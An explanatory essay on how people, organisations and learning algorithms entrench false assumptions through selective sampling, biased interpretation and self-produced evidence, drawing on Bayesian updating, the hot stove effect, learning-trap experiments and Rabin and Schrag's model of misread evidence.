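# How Learning Systems Entrench Their Own Assumptions, and Whether Regular Challenge Keeps Them Revisable

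## What does it mean for an assumption to reinforce itself?

A learning system is anything that changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to evidence, such as a person, a company, an algorithm or an AI model. Every learning system relies on assumptions, which are beliefs it uses when it acts or interprets evidence, whether or not it has stated them. Assumptions are unavoidable because no system can examine everything, or interpret a result without some idea of what results usually mean. But a false assumption can shape the evidence that would have exposed it. Psychologists study part of this problem as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Sociologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have encountered other parts of it.

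A recruiter who assumes that graduates of one college perform badly can reinforce that assumption by three routes. The first is selection, in which she uses the assumption to choose which evidence to collect. She hires few of these graduates, so she rarely sees one at work. The second is interpretation. When one of the few she hired makes a mistake, she reads it as typical, though she would blame the same mistake by anyone else on a bad week. The third is production, in which a learner's own actions change the world or the data it later learns from. She gives these graduates dull, badly supported assignments, on which almost anyone would do poorly, and later consults performance records full of poor results she helped cause.

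None of this requires her to be stupid or malicious. Every entry in her files could be accurate.

### Two rules for learning

A learner's prior is the probability it gives a claim before it takes in a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. The standard rule for getting from one to the other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents as conditionalization, sets the new probability of a claim equal to its old probability conditional on the evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*:

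posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the recruiter is 80% sure that the college's graduates are weak, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks a weak graduate delivers a strong first project one time in four, and an ordinary graduate one time in two. If a new hire from the college delivers a strong project, the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.5, or one half, so her odds fall to 2 to 1 and her confidence to 67%. If the project is disappointing, the ratio is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, so her odds rise to 6 to 1 and her confidence to about 86%.

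Each route interferes with this calculation at a different step. If she hires nobody from the college, she has no ratio to multiply by. If she dismisses the strong project as luck, she uses a ratio of 1 instead of the correct one half, and stays at 80%.

The production route is worse, because her arithmetic can be perfect. Suppose her belief is false and these graduates are ordinary, but anyone given the assignments she hands out would produce a strong project only one time in four. Over twenty hires she sees about five strong projects and fifteen disappointing ones. She starts at odds of 4 to 1, halves them for each strong project and multiplies them by 1.5 for each disappointing one, and ends at about 55 to 1, or 98%. Those twenty projects carried no information about the graduates. On fair assignments she would have seen about ten of each, and the same arithmetic would have lowered her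 confidence to 18%.

Plenty of learners do not handle probabilities at all and just keep a running estimate of how good each option is. The usual rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error is the observed outcome minus the old estimate, and the learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. If the recruiter has a learning rate of 0.2 and rates the college 3 out of 10, a new hire from the college who performs at 8 raises the rating to 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards), gives a version of this rule with a constant learning rate. A constant rate suits a changing environment because old outcomes gradually lose their weight.

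The rule corrects errors only when new outcomes arrive. If a recruiter rates the college at 3 and therefore stops hiring from it, the rating stays at 3 indefinitely, even if it is wrong. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. In principle, the remedy is exploration, which means trying an option to learn about it even though another looks better now.

### When the direction of an update is predictable

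Bayes' rule has a consequence that offers a way of detecting a learner that favours its own beliefs. Before the evidence comes in, a coherent Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior. This is the martingale property; mathematicians use the word "martingale" for a process that behaves like a fair game, in which the expected gain is always zero. For a claim H and evidence E that could turn out in several ways e:

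E[P(H | E)] = Σ P(H | e) P(e) = P(H)

The sum weights the posterior after each possible result by the probability the learner gives that result. Each term is the probability that H is true and e happens, so adding the terms over every e gives the probability of H. In the recruiter's case, she expects a strong project with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Her probability for H therefore has a 30% chance of falling by about 13 points and a 70% chance of rising by about 6. Weighted by their chances, the fall and the rise are each 4 points, so they cancel.

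The recruiter's confidence will probably rise, but her expected change is zero because the more likely change is also the smaller one. The common phrasing, "you cannot predict which way a Bayesian will move", is therefore slightly wrong. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper example. An analyst starts undecided between two hypotheses, that a process succeeds exactly half the time and that its success rate could be anything, and then sees five successes in a row. The analyst's confidence in the second hypothesis rises to 0.84. A sixth success is about 80% likely and would add 0.06, while a failure is about 20% likely and would subtract 0.24. The expected change is zero even during a winning streak, and it remains zero if the analyst looks ahead a hundred observations instead of one.

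A predictable average change in confidence is a sign of trouble. If the recruiter could tell today that next month's evidence would, on average, make her more confident, she would already have whatever reason there is for the extra confidence, so she should be that confident today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, arguing that a rational agent should have made any predictable update in the previous cycle.

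He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They define belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings, regardless of evidence. Across many questions they fit a straight line to the change in belief against the prior:

change in belief = β₁ × prior + β₀ + noise

The martingale property implies a slope β₁ of zero. If the slope is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which is entrenchment. If it is negative, the learner over-reacts and swings back. A learner that drifted upward by the same amount on every question would also violate the property, but the drift would show up in β₀ and leave the slope at zero. The measurement needs many cases because, as He and colleagues point out, a single biased update is hard to tell from a justified one. Its main advantage is that it can be made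 without the right answers.

It also has a limit. The average in the formula uses the learner's own probabilities for the evidence, while an observer counts the evidence that actually turns up. The recruiter expects strong projects 30% of the time but, because of her assignments, gets them 25% of the time, so her belief rises on average by about a point after the first hire even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) proves more generally that if there are finitely many possibilities and the prior rules none of them out, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule under some beliefs about the evidence. The average posterior must equal the prior only when the learner is right about how often each kind of evidence occurs. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of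 Bayesian rationality, but the 2024 revision of Molavi's paper does not support a claim that strong.

A predictable drift can therefore come from bad updating, a wrong model of the evidence, or even excessive caution. For example, a learner whose "70%" claims are true nine times in ten will show a positive slope while good evidence corrects its estimates. The slope is best treated as a warning that doesn't identify the cause.

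Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can ever foresee which way their own beliefs will shift. Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that political sorting routinely produces such foreseeable shifts. The reply *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* gives an example. A young man is undecided on two political questions and sees no connection between them, so he is also undecided on whether they have the same answer. He knows that he will soon form opinions on both, and that nearly everyone who does so answers yes to both or no to both. He can therefore foresee becoming more confident that the two questions have the same answer. Dorst holds that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure how to interpret it. The reply disputes this. Even if Dorst is right, the foreseeable shift is worth noticing,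 because it can be reasonable for the young man and still move him away from the truth.

### Three things that look similar

Inherited bias is the easiest to confuse with self-reinforcement. Suppose the recruiter took her opinion from a predecessor's careless report. Her belief is false because her data were bad, but if she goes on hiring, assigning and judging fairly, new evidence will gradually correct it. Language models likewise acquire human biases from their training text. An inherited bias becomes self-reinforcing only if it affects what evidence the learner sees next or how the learner interprets that evidence. Often, bad data supply the false belief and one of the three routes then sustains it.

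Someone who has fairly tested a claim fifty times should be confident in it and expect the next test to agree, so being hard to move doesn't by itself show that a belief is reinforcing itself. A more useful check is whether the learner would have reached the same belief in the same world if it had started from the opposite one. Earned confidence passes this check, given enough evidence, but the recruiter's belief doesn't, because with a good opinion of the college she would have handed out better assignments and collected better results.

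A self-fulfilling prophecy also fails that test, but here the belief becomes true. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with an invented bank that is sound until depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. According to Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, someone believes that a thing has some property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives it that property. If the believer only imagines the last step, Biggs classes the case as confirmation bias. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the cause and think the belief was true all along. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so the convention is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

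The recruiter's case is close to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Her graduates have poor records, but their ability has not changed, and a fair trial would still show it. If ten years of dull work had made them less skilled, the prophecy would have fulfilled itself, and a fair trial would confirm her belief. Finding the error would then require treating people differently from the outset and comparing how they turn out. Biggs describes experiments of this form, in which researchers tell teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, have high potential, and compare those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year.

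### Where the idea comes from

The interpretation route is the oldest part of the story. In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon, in *The new Organon*, wrote that the understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Bacon retold the story of a man shown a temple picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, who asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), described selection as a deliberate policy, which he named the method of tenacity: one holds to a belief by keeping out of view whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Merton's essay supplied production. White trade unionists, Merton argued, excluded Black workers as natural strikebreakers,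 and by shutting them out of other jobs left many of them little choice but to break strikes. (Merton saw the interpretation route too: long working hours made Lincoln industrious, and showed the "sweatshop mentality" of Jewish and Japanese Americans.)

Organisations can entrench assumptions through routine. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compares most corporate learning to a thermostat that holds a room at 68 degrees. The thermostat corrects departures from that setting, which is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would include asking whether 68 is the right setting, and Argyris thought most organisations suppress it, often without realising. The managers of one large newspaper, who dealt with each other mainly as rivals, hoped that a new structure and a tighter financial system would end the rivalry. A year later some errors had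 gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system. Argyris calls the lessons such organisations learn "self-sealing".

### Argument and test

A challenge is any deliberate attempt to find out whether an assumption is false, and it can be made by argument or by test. Suppose a colleague tells the recruiter at 98% that those assignments would have defeated anyone, so the twenty projects aren't evidence either way. If she accepts this, every likelihood ratio becomes 1 and she returns to 80%, which is a large correction from one conversation. But argument alone is unlikely to take her much lower, because nobody has any results from fair assignments to cite. To get those results, she has to run a test by hiring some of the graduates, giving them ordinary work and seeing how they do.

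Peirce and Merton both doubted that argument achieves even this much. Peirce thought that phrasing a proposition as a question does not start an inquiry unless there is "a real and living doubt" behind it. If he is right, scheduling a discussion is not enough to keep beliefs open. Merton expected little from educational campaigns against prejudice. He pointed instead to changes in unions' conduct, noting that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. This evidence is suggestive, but the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Biggs raises a further difficulty about another of Merton's examples, the unequal schooling of Black children. If white Americans' belief in Black inferiority was mostly a rationalisation of hatred and fear, refuting the belief would not have changed their behaviour.

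A test is still vulnerable to bias because somebody has to interpret the result. Some writers call a belief a trapped prior when it is so strong that even contrary evidence seems to support it. A recruiter with such a belief will find fault with even the best project. It would help if someone who does not know which college each candidate attended graded the projects.

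## How does avoiding an option keep a false belief about it alive?

The recruiter who stopped hiring from a college was stuck with a rating that was too low. If her rating had been too high, she would have kept hiring, and a run of mediocre employees would have brought it down. Luck can cause either mistake, but only the overly high rating gets corrected. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

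Denrell and March showed that a learner who merely repeats what has worked will drift away from risky and unfamiliar options, even without any dislike of risk. A risky option produces more bad first impressions than a safe option with the same average, and after a bad first impression the learner tends not to try the option again, so the impression goes uncorrected. This could explain why people and organisations so often look timid, which is usually attributed to temperament and culture.

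### When the learner only cuts back

Even partial avoidance can bias a belief. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of university A but takes a few from university B when too few from A accept its offers. The firm keeps learning about B, but more slowly, which is enough to bias its opinion.

Denrell shows this with a two-period case. An option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner then averages everything. This is as even-handed as processing can be, yet the expected final average is −0.141, and Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners end below zero. (The exact share is 58.5%.)

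The bias arises because the first two samples carry more weight in the final average when fewer samples follow. If they average +1 and ten more samples follow, each with an expected value of zero, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1 and only one more such sample follows, the expected final average is −2/3.

The first average is positive half the time, and its mean in those cases is 0.564. Its two samples then make up a sixth of all samples taken, so the expected final average is 0.094. In the other half of cases, the mean is −0.564 and the two samples make up two thirds of the total, so the expected final average is −0.376. Averaging 0.094 and −0.376 gives the full figure of −0.141.

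For k first samples, followed by h more if their average exceeds a cutoff c and l more if it does not, Denrell's general formula is:

E[final average] = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. In the example c is 0, so the last factor equals 1. The bias grows with σ, so it is larger for noisier options. It vanishes when h equals l, and it changes sign when the learner investigates more after a bad start than after a good one. For example, a head office that sends extra inspectors only to departments with poor first results will tend to overrate its departments.

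Denrell proves that the bias runs in the same direction whenever a better first average leads to a larger second sample, even without the normal distribution or the two fixed sample sizes. The same is true for a learner who updates with a constant learning rate. For a learner who averages, the bias fades as samples accumulate, so the damage occurs in the short run, when employers make most hiring decisions.

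### Does Bayes' rule help?

The learner in this example naively trusts an average of three samples as much as an average of twelve, which a Bayesian would not do. Denrell therefore repeats the exercise with learners who know that the options' true means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and who apply Bayes' rule to whatever they see.

The bias disappears when averaged over all these learners, because the martingale property holds however a learner decides on the size of the second sample. But most learners still end up with an estimate below zero, even though they all know that only half of all options are below zero. The share is 53.4% when the noise in each payoff has a variance of 1, and 57.7% when it has a standard deviation of 5. (Denrell describes the second case as a variance of 5, but that gives 55.9%.)

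The two results are compatible because the pessimists are less sure of their estimates. A learner with only three poor results discounts them and ends with an estimate a little below zero, while one with twelve good results ends well above it. In the 53.4% case, the optimists' estimates are on average about 15% further from zero than the pessimists', which exactly offsets the optimists' smaller number. A count of learners would still show a majority of pessimists, though none of them reasoned badly.

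### Giving up for good

Denrell's learners always take at least one more sample. If a learner stops sampling an option altogether, the error becomes permanent. This can happen in a simple gamble of the kind economists and computer scientists call a bandit, after the slot machine. A safe option always pays 0.5. An unknown option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so it is better on average, but the learner does not know this. The learner tries the unknown option and drops it as soon as failures exceed successes, which is when its observed success rate falls below the 0.5 that the safe option pays.

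Let q be the probability that failures ever get ahead, starting from level. With probability 0.3 the first trial fails and the learner drops the option at once. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and successes lead by one. To get from there to a deficit, the count must first fall back to level and then fall one further. Each of these falls has probability q, because each is the same problem as the original one, so the two together have probability q². Hence:

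q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43), and the smaller is the right one. The chance of having dropped the option within a given number of trials starts at zero. Putting any number from 0 to 0.3/0.7 into the right-hand side gives a number no greater than 0.3/0.7, so the chance never exceeds 0.3/0.7.

So 43% of learners permanently abandon the better option, and seven in ten of those do so after a single trial. From then on, the safe option pays 0.5 and gives no information about the other. Theorems showing that beliefs converge on the truth assume that relevant evidence keeps arriving, but this learner no longer gets any. If the unknown option had instead paid with probability 0.3, making it worse than the safe one, the learner would certainly have dropped it eventually. Overestimates therefore don't last in this example, but an underestimate can be permanent.

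The rule is short-sighted because it compares only the immediate rewards the two options seem to offer. Trying the unknown option also provides information, and a learner with a long future can use a good discovery many times, so it would tolerate some early failures. If it drops the option only when failures outnumber successes by three, the count has to fall three separate steps, and the chance of abandoning the good option is 0.43³, or about 8%. With a limit of five, the chance is 1.4%.

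Patience is a disadvantage when the option is bad. At a success rate of 0.3, each extra step of tolerance takes 2.5 trials on average and loses 0.2 units a trial, so a limit of five loses 2.5 units in all, while a limit of one loses 0.5. Wrongly dropping the good option loses 0.2 units on every later trial, which adds up to more than 2.5 units after thirteen trials. The loss from patience is therefore small for anyone who expects to choose many times. But any finite limit leaves some chance of permanently rejecting a good option, and a learner who gives less weight to the distant future will always have a finite limit, because after enough failures the possible gain no longer justifies another trial. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off: learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely, or who remember less reliably, are less likely to reject a good option too early and more likely to persist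 with a bad one.

People do seem to value information. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, found that people who could learn about an option only by trying it tried it more at the start than people who would learn the result whether or not they tried it. They also note that the hot stove effect with a single noisy option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The 43% therefore describes how a rule behaves, not how often people give up on good things. The laboratory evidence is much stronger for situations where people have to generalise from one option to others.

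### Learning traps

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. In its best-known example, the trap forms without any noise in the feedback. Participants play beekeepers who see one cartoon bee at a time and choose to approach or avoid it. Approaching a friendly bee earns one point of honey, approaching a dangerous one loses three points, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. The bees differ in features such as number of legs and body pattern. A bee is dangerous only if it has two particular features together, such as two legs and a dotted body.

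Some participants get full feedback, so they learn whether each bee was dangerous even if they avoided it. The others get contingent feedback, which covers only the bees they approach. Suppose a participant in the second group is stung by a two-legged dotted bee and concludes that dotted bees are dangerous. From then on, this participant avoids all dotted bees, including the harmless six-legged ones, and is never stung again, so the rule seems perfect to them. But it earns only 8 points for every 16 bees, while the correct rule would earn 12.

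*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that in the 2018 study, only about 20% of participants with contingent feedback learned the two-feature rule, while about 45% settled for a one-feature rule. Most of those with full feedback learned the correct rule. Li, Gureckis and Hayes repeated the contingent version in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) and found 39.1% of participants in the trap.

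In a simulation in the 2015 paper by Rich and Gureckis, the trap came from which bees the learner got no feedback on, rather than from getting less feedback overall. The program, which learns which features to pay attention to, fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials. Preventing it from narrowing its attention also removed the trap, but made it perform worse under full feedback. Ignoring features that seem irrelevant usually helps learning, but it does harm here because the learner also stops approaching the bees that would show a feature to be relevant.

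In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) asked whether chance early experiences could push people into the trap. They gave 456 people 96 learning trials each, then tested them on 16 trials without feedback. They counted a participant as using a rule if at least 15 of the 16 choices fitted it.

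One group saw the bees in random order. A second group got an unlucky order. For the first 18 trials they saw dangerous bees and only some of the harmless kinds, so a single feature predicted which bees were dangerous. The harmless bees that break that rule first appeared on trial 19. A third group got an order meant to protect them, in which every harmless kind appeared before the first dangerous bee. The table shows the share of participants who used each rule in the final test. The rest fitted neither rule.

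| Early order | One-feature rule, full feedback | One-feature rule, contingent feedback | Two-feature rule, full feedback | Two-feature rule, contingent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% | 72% | 48% |
| Unlucky | 8% | 42.7% | 72% | 40% |
| Protective | 3.7% | 28.9% | 83.8% | 54% |

With random order, contingent feedback raised the share in the trap from 5.3% to 21.3%, and the unlucky order doubled that to 42.7%. These participants still had 78 learning trials after the misleading start, with plenty of harmless bees to try. Those who had the same start but full feedback mostly recovered. Liu and colleagues' chosen model of rule use has no term for an interaction between order and feedback, so the contrast between the two columns is less certain than it looks. However, their estimates of participants' attention do show order mattering more under contingent feedback. The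 effect of the unlucky order appeared again when they replaced the bees with abstract figures.

Attempts to prevent the trap were less successful. The protective order did not reduce it in the main experiment, and a revised version with more dangerous bees early on did not produce more two-feature learners than random order did. Only the repetition with abstract figures showed fewer people in the trap. People may stay in the trap partly because they still score fairly well. Under contingent feedback, one-feature learners finished with about 98 points on average, compared with 123 for two-feature learners and 85 for participants who never found a consistent rule.

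Reversing the payoffs did work. When Li and colleagues changed the game so that approaching most bees lost a point and approaching the special combination earned three, the odds that a participant would use the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule in the final test were about eight times higher. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention. The hot stove effect is a simpler explanation. In the reversed game, a participant who wrongly concludes that all dotted bees are good approaches every dotted bee and loses a point on half of them. The mistake is now an overestimate, so acting on it produces the losses that correct it.

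In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and children in the early school years explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better. The adults were presumably better at avoiding losses, the habit that leads learners into the trap.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Noise and narrow attention can both produce what Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, call a self-confirming biased belief, an inaccurate belief that lasts because acting on it prevents its falsification. In their example, which has neither noise nor features, someone believes that option A is worth 50 and option B is worth 100, when A is really worth 150 and B is worth exactly 100. The person picks B, receives 100 as expected, and becomes more confident without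 testing the false belief about A.

Such a belief arises when a learner's actions depend on its beliefs and the information it gets depends on its actions. Park and Puranam distinguish this from confirmation bias because the cause is the task, in which people earn and learn through the same choice, and even an unbiased reasoner can form such a belief. A later review, *Self-Confirming Biased Beliefs in Organizational “Learning by Doing”* (Park, Puranam and Zhou, 2021), uses the idea to bring together several learning failures that earlier researchers had described separately.

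According to Park and Puranam, a learner that avoids an option because of a false belief can correct that belief in only two ways. It can explore by acting against its own beliefs, or it can get evidence that does not come from its own actions. Colleagues are a natural source of such evidence, and Park and Puranam ask whether it is better to learn what colleagues think or to watch what they do and the results they get.

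Suppose two recruiters are choosing between college A, whose graduates actually perform at 8 out of 10, and college B, whose graduates perform at 6. Both rate B correctly, but the first rates A at 3 and the second rates it at 7. If they discuss their ratings and settle on the average, both now rate A at 5 and hire from B, so neither will ever find out that A's graduates are better. Averaging has replaced the only rating that would have led either of them to hire from A. If they instead keep their own ratings and watch each other's results, the second recruiter hires from A and the first sees its graduates performing at 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, five such results raise the first recruiter's rating of A from 3 to 6.4, and she switches to A.

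Sharing opinions can also help both recruiters. If the second recruiter had rated A at 10, the average would have been 6.5, and both would have hired from A and discovered its real quality. Learners who share beliefs correct the error as long as the shared belief still leads someone to try the neglected option, but they reinforce it if agreement stops the last person from trying it.

Park and Puranam simulated pairs of learners who started with random opinions about a set of options, typically 50. At first, pairs who shared beliefs and pairs who observed each other both did better than learners working alone, although neither member of a pair knew more than the other. Later, the pairs who shared beliefs fell behind those who observed each other, and eventually behind the lone learners too, because they had converged early on the same choices. Pairs who did both behaved much like pairs who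 only shared beliefs. When Park and Puranam gave all the learners feedback on every option, the advantage of having a partner disappeared within a few rounds, because a partner had helped mainly by providing results from options the learner was not trying.

Convergence is sometimes better. In simulations, learners did better by sharing beliefs when they had many options with similar payoffs and little time, because a long search for the best option would have lost more than it gained. Observation worked better when there were few options, large differences between them and plenty of time. The model assumes that sharing beliefs means averaging them, which real colleagues may not do.

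Experiments with people support part of this account. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025), participants played the bee game alone, watched another player's choices without seeing the outcomes, and then played again. Among trapped participants, 93.3% of those who watched a player with the same wrong rule stayed trapped, while nearly 40% of those who watched a player with the correct rule went on to find it. In a second experiment, about 30% escaped after watching a player with the opposite wrong rule, who was no better informed than they were but approached bees they had been avoiding. The groups were small, with about 50 trapped participants in each experiment.

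Budiono and colleagues got weaker results when participants only watched a partner, perhaps because they saw the partner's choices one at a time between their own. In their second experiment, a third of trapped participants escaped after watching a partner with the correct rule, and fewer than 10% after watching one with the opposite wrong rule. None of the 19 who carried on alone escaped. In a third experiment, participants also read the partner's rule in words, and the escape rates rose to 80% with a correct partner and just over 30% with a wrong one. This does not clearly favour sharing beliefs, because participants did not have to compromise between their own belief and the partner's, as the simulated learners did. They learned from the description what the partner's choices meant, and could then test the avoided bees for themselves. More than 15% of those who read a different wrong rule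 adopted it without testing anything, and so moved from one trap to another.

*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports a larger set of five experiments. They confirm that watching a partner helps, but that most trapped learners remain trapped even after seeing the best rule in use. The main obstacle was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices.

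### Is missing feedback the whole explanation?

Full feedback protected most people in the bee game, but the economist Pedro Bordalo disputes that seeing every outcome makes a learner safe. In *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, his conference slides on the 2018 study, Bordalo (2025) points out that information is often freely available and people still do not explore. Shoppers stay loyal to Coke or Pepsi although they know both drinks well and the relative prices vary a good deal. Bordalo attributes this to memory: the familiar brand comes to mind more easily, so shoppers hardly consider the alternative.

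Bordalo also cites a more direct counterexample, a 2024 experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel. They told participants that a disease was rare and that a test for it was accurate. In each round, participants saw a test result, estimated the chance of disease and then learned the truth, whatever they had guessed. Many people overlook how rare the disease is and trust a positive result too much. The participants kept making this mistake for up to 200 rounds, despite the feedback. Others who received no statistics and had only the outcomes to learn from formed more accurate beliefs.

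## How does a belief distort the reading of evidence against it?

The people who misjudged the disease test saw every result and kept making the same mistake. Seeing the evidence does not help much if a learner's current opinion changes what the evidence seems to show.

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) recounts an experiment by Darley and Gross in which prior beliefs distorted how people read mixed evidence. Seventy students judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. One group learned that her parents were college graduates and watched a video of her playing in a well-to-do neighbourhood. The other learned that her parents had only finished high school and watched her playing in a poor one. Half of each group rated her straight away, and their average ratings were grade 4.29 in the first group and 3.90 in the second. The rest first watched a second video, the same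 for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. The extra evidence had more than doubled the gap between the groups, from 0.39 of a grade to 0.96.

Darley and Gross's experiment is better evidence than the famous study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same research and moved further apart. Darley and Gross created the first impressions themselves, in two groups that were otherwise alike. The people in the death penalty study had picked their own sides, so the two sides may have read research differently regardless of their current beliefs.

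### A random walk that leans the wrong way

Rabin and Schrag modelled the long-run effects of such misreading. Suppose the recruiter hires from two colleges, has no idea which produces better graduates, and each month compares one new hire from each. Each comparison favours the better college with probability θ (theta), independently of the others. While she is undecided, she reads every comparison correctly. Once she leans towards one college, she still reads supporting comparisons correctly, but with probability q she misreads a contrary one as supporting. She doesn't know she does this, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she saw.

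Suppose she leans towards the wrong college. A comparison can seem to support her in two ways. It may really favour the wrong college, with probability 1 − θ, or it may favour the right one and she misreads it, with probability qθ. The total is:

chance of apparent support = (1 − θ) + qθ

Her false belief tends to strengthen if this is more than one half. That requires qθ > θ − 1/2, and dividing by θ gives the threshold:

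q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is one sixth. Suppose she misreads a quarter of contrary comparisons, so q is 0.25, which is above the threshold. Out of 100 comparisons, about 60 contradict her and 40 support her. She misreads 15 of the 60 as support, so she believes she has seen 55 in favour and 45 against, and more evidence makes her judgement worse on average.

Because every comparison is equally strong, her belief depends only on how far one college is ahead in her count. Each extra point of lead multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of ten gives odds of 58 to 1. The lead moves up or down by one each month, which makes it a random walk, with chances that depend on where she stands:

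| Her current view | Next step towards the wrong college | Next step towards the right college |
|---|---|---|
| Leans to the wrong college | 55% | 45% |
| Undecided | 40% | 60% |
| Leans to the right college | 30% | 70% |

Let r be the chance that the wrong college, once one point ahead, ever loses its lead. The equation has the same form as the one for the abandoned gamble, r = 0.45 + 0.55r², and its smaller solution is 0.45/0.55, or 81.8%. A wrong leaning therefore has an 18.2% chance of lasting forever. The same calculation for a right leaning gives a 57.1% chance.

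Each time she stops being undecided, she has a 0.4 × 0.182 = 7.3% chance of settling permanently on the false hypothesis and a 0.6 × 0.571 = 34.3% chance of settling permanently on the true one. Otherwise she becomes undecided again, and the same chances apply. Even with unlimited evidence that mostly contradicts the false hypothesis, a learner who starts neutral therefore has a 7.3/(7.3 + 34.3) = 17.5% chance of growing ever more certain of it, compared with zero if she did not misread evidence.

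The 17.5% differ from the rest mostly because of early luck. There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. *First Impression Bias* (Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues, 2021) found that stock analysts issued optimistic forecasts for companies that had done particularly well in the year before the analysts began following them. A particularly bad year made their forecasts pessimistic, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. These findings fit the model, although analysts who read the evidence correctly but update slowly could produce a similar pattern.

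Rabin and Schrag correctly note that a model in which the learner dismisses contrary evidence gives the same kind of results as one in which she misreads it, but the learner has to be much more stubborn. If the recruiter writes off a quarter of contrary comparisons as flukes and learns nothing from them, she counts 40 in favour and 45 against, and eventually gives up her false belief. To keep it, she would have to dismiss more than a third, which is twice the threshold for misreading.

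### Weak evidence and mixed records

One would expect misreading to do most damage when the evidence is strong, because there is more to lose. The model gives the opposite result. As θ falls towards one half, so does the threshold for q, until almost any misreading is enough. A wrong opinion formed beforehand also takes longer to overturn. Take a learner who starts 60% sure of the false hypothesis and misreads a third of contrary signals. If the signals are right 60% of the time, the learner has a 51% chance of staying wrong for ever. If they are right 55.1% of the time, the chance is 79%. (Rabin and Schrag wonder whether real people pay any attention to signals that weak.)

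The distortion also depends on the form of the evidence. A teacher can read an unclear answer as creative or as stupid, depending on who wrote it, but has much less room to do this with multiple-choice answers, so multiple choice lowers q in the model.

Rabin and Schrag also work out how an outsider who knows about the bias should interpret the learner's opinion. If the outsider knows only which hypothesis the learner favours, the outsider should favour it too, since biased learners are still right more often than not. But the outsider should usually be less confident than the learner, and when the record is mixed, the outsider can even have reason to favour the other hypothesis. Suppose θ is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the learner reports four signals for A and three for B. The learner's odds are 3 to 1 in favour of A, but the outsider's should be about 1.6 to 1 in favour of B. A learner who leans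 towards A would report support for A almost regardless of the truth, so those reports carry little information, whereas a report against A must have been a real signal against A. With a bias this strong, such a mixed record occurs in only a little over half a percent of cases.

Recent converts are an exception. Someone who long favoured B and has only just started to favour A has probably been misreading evidence for A all that time, so they should be more confident in A than they are.

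### Trapped priors

In this model, the learner misreads evidence at the same rate however confident they are. Rabin and Schrag think it would be more realistic for the rate to rise with confidence. The learner might then be able to correct a mild false belief but not a strong one, which is close to what some writers mean by a trapped prior.

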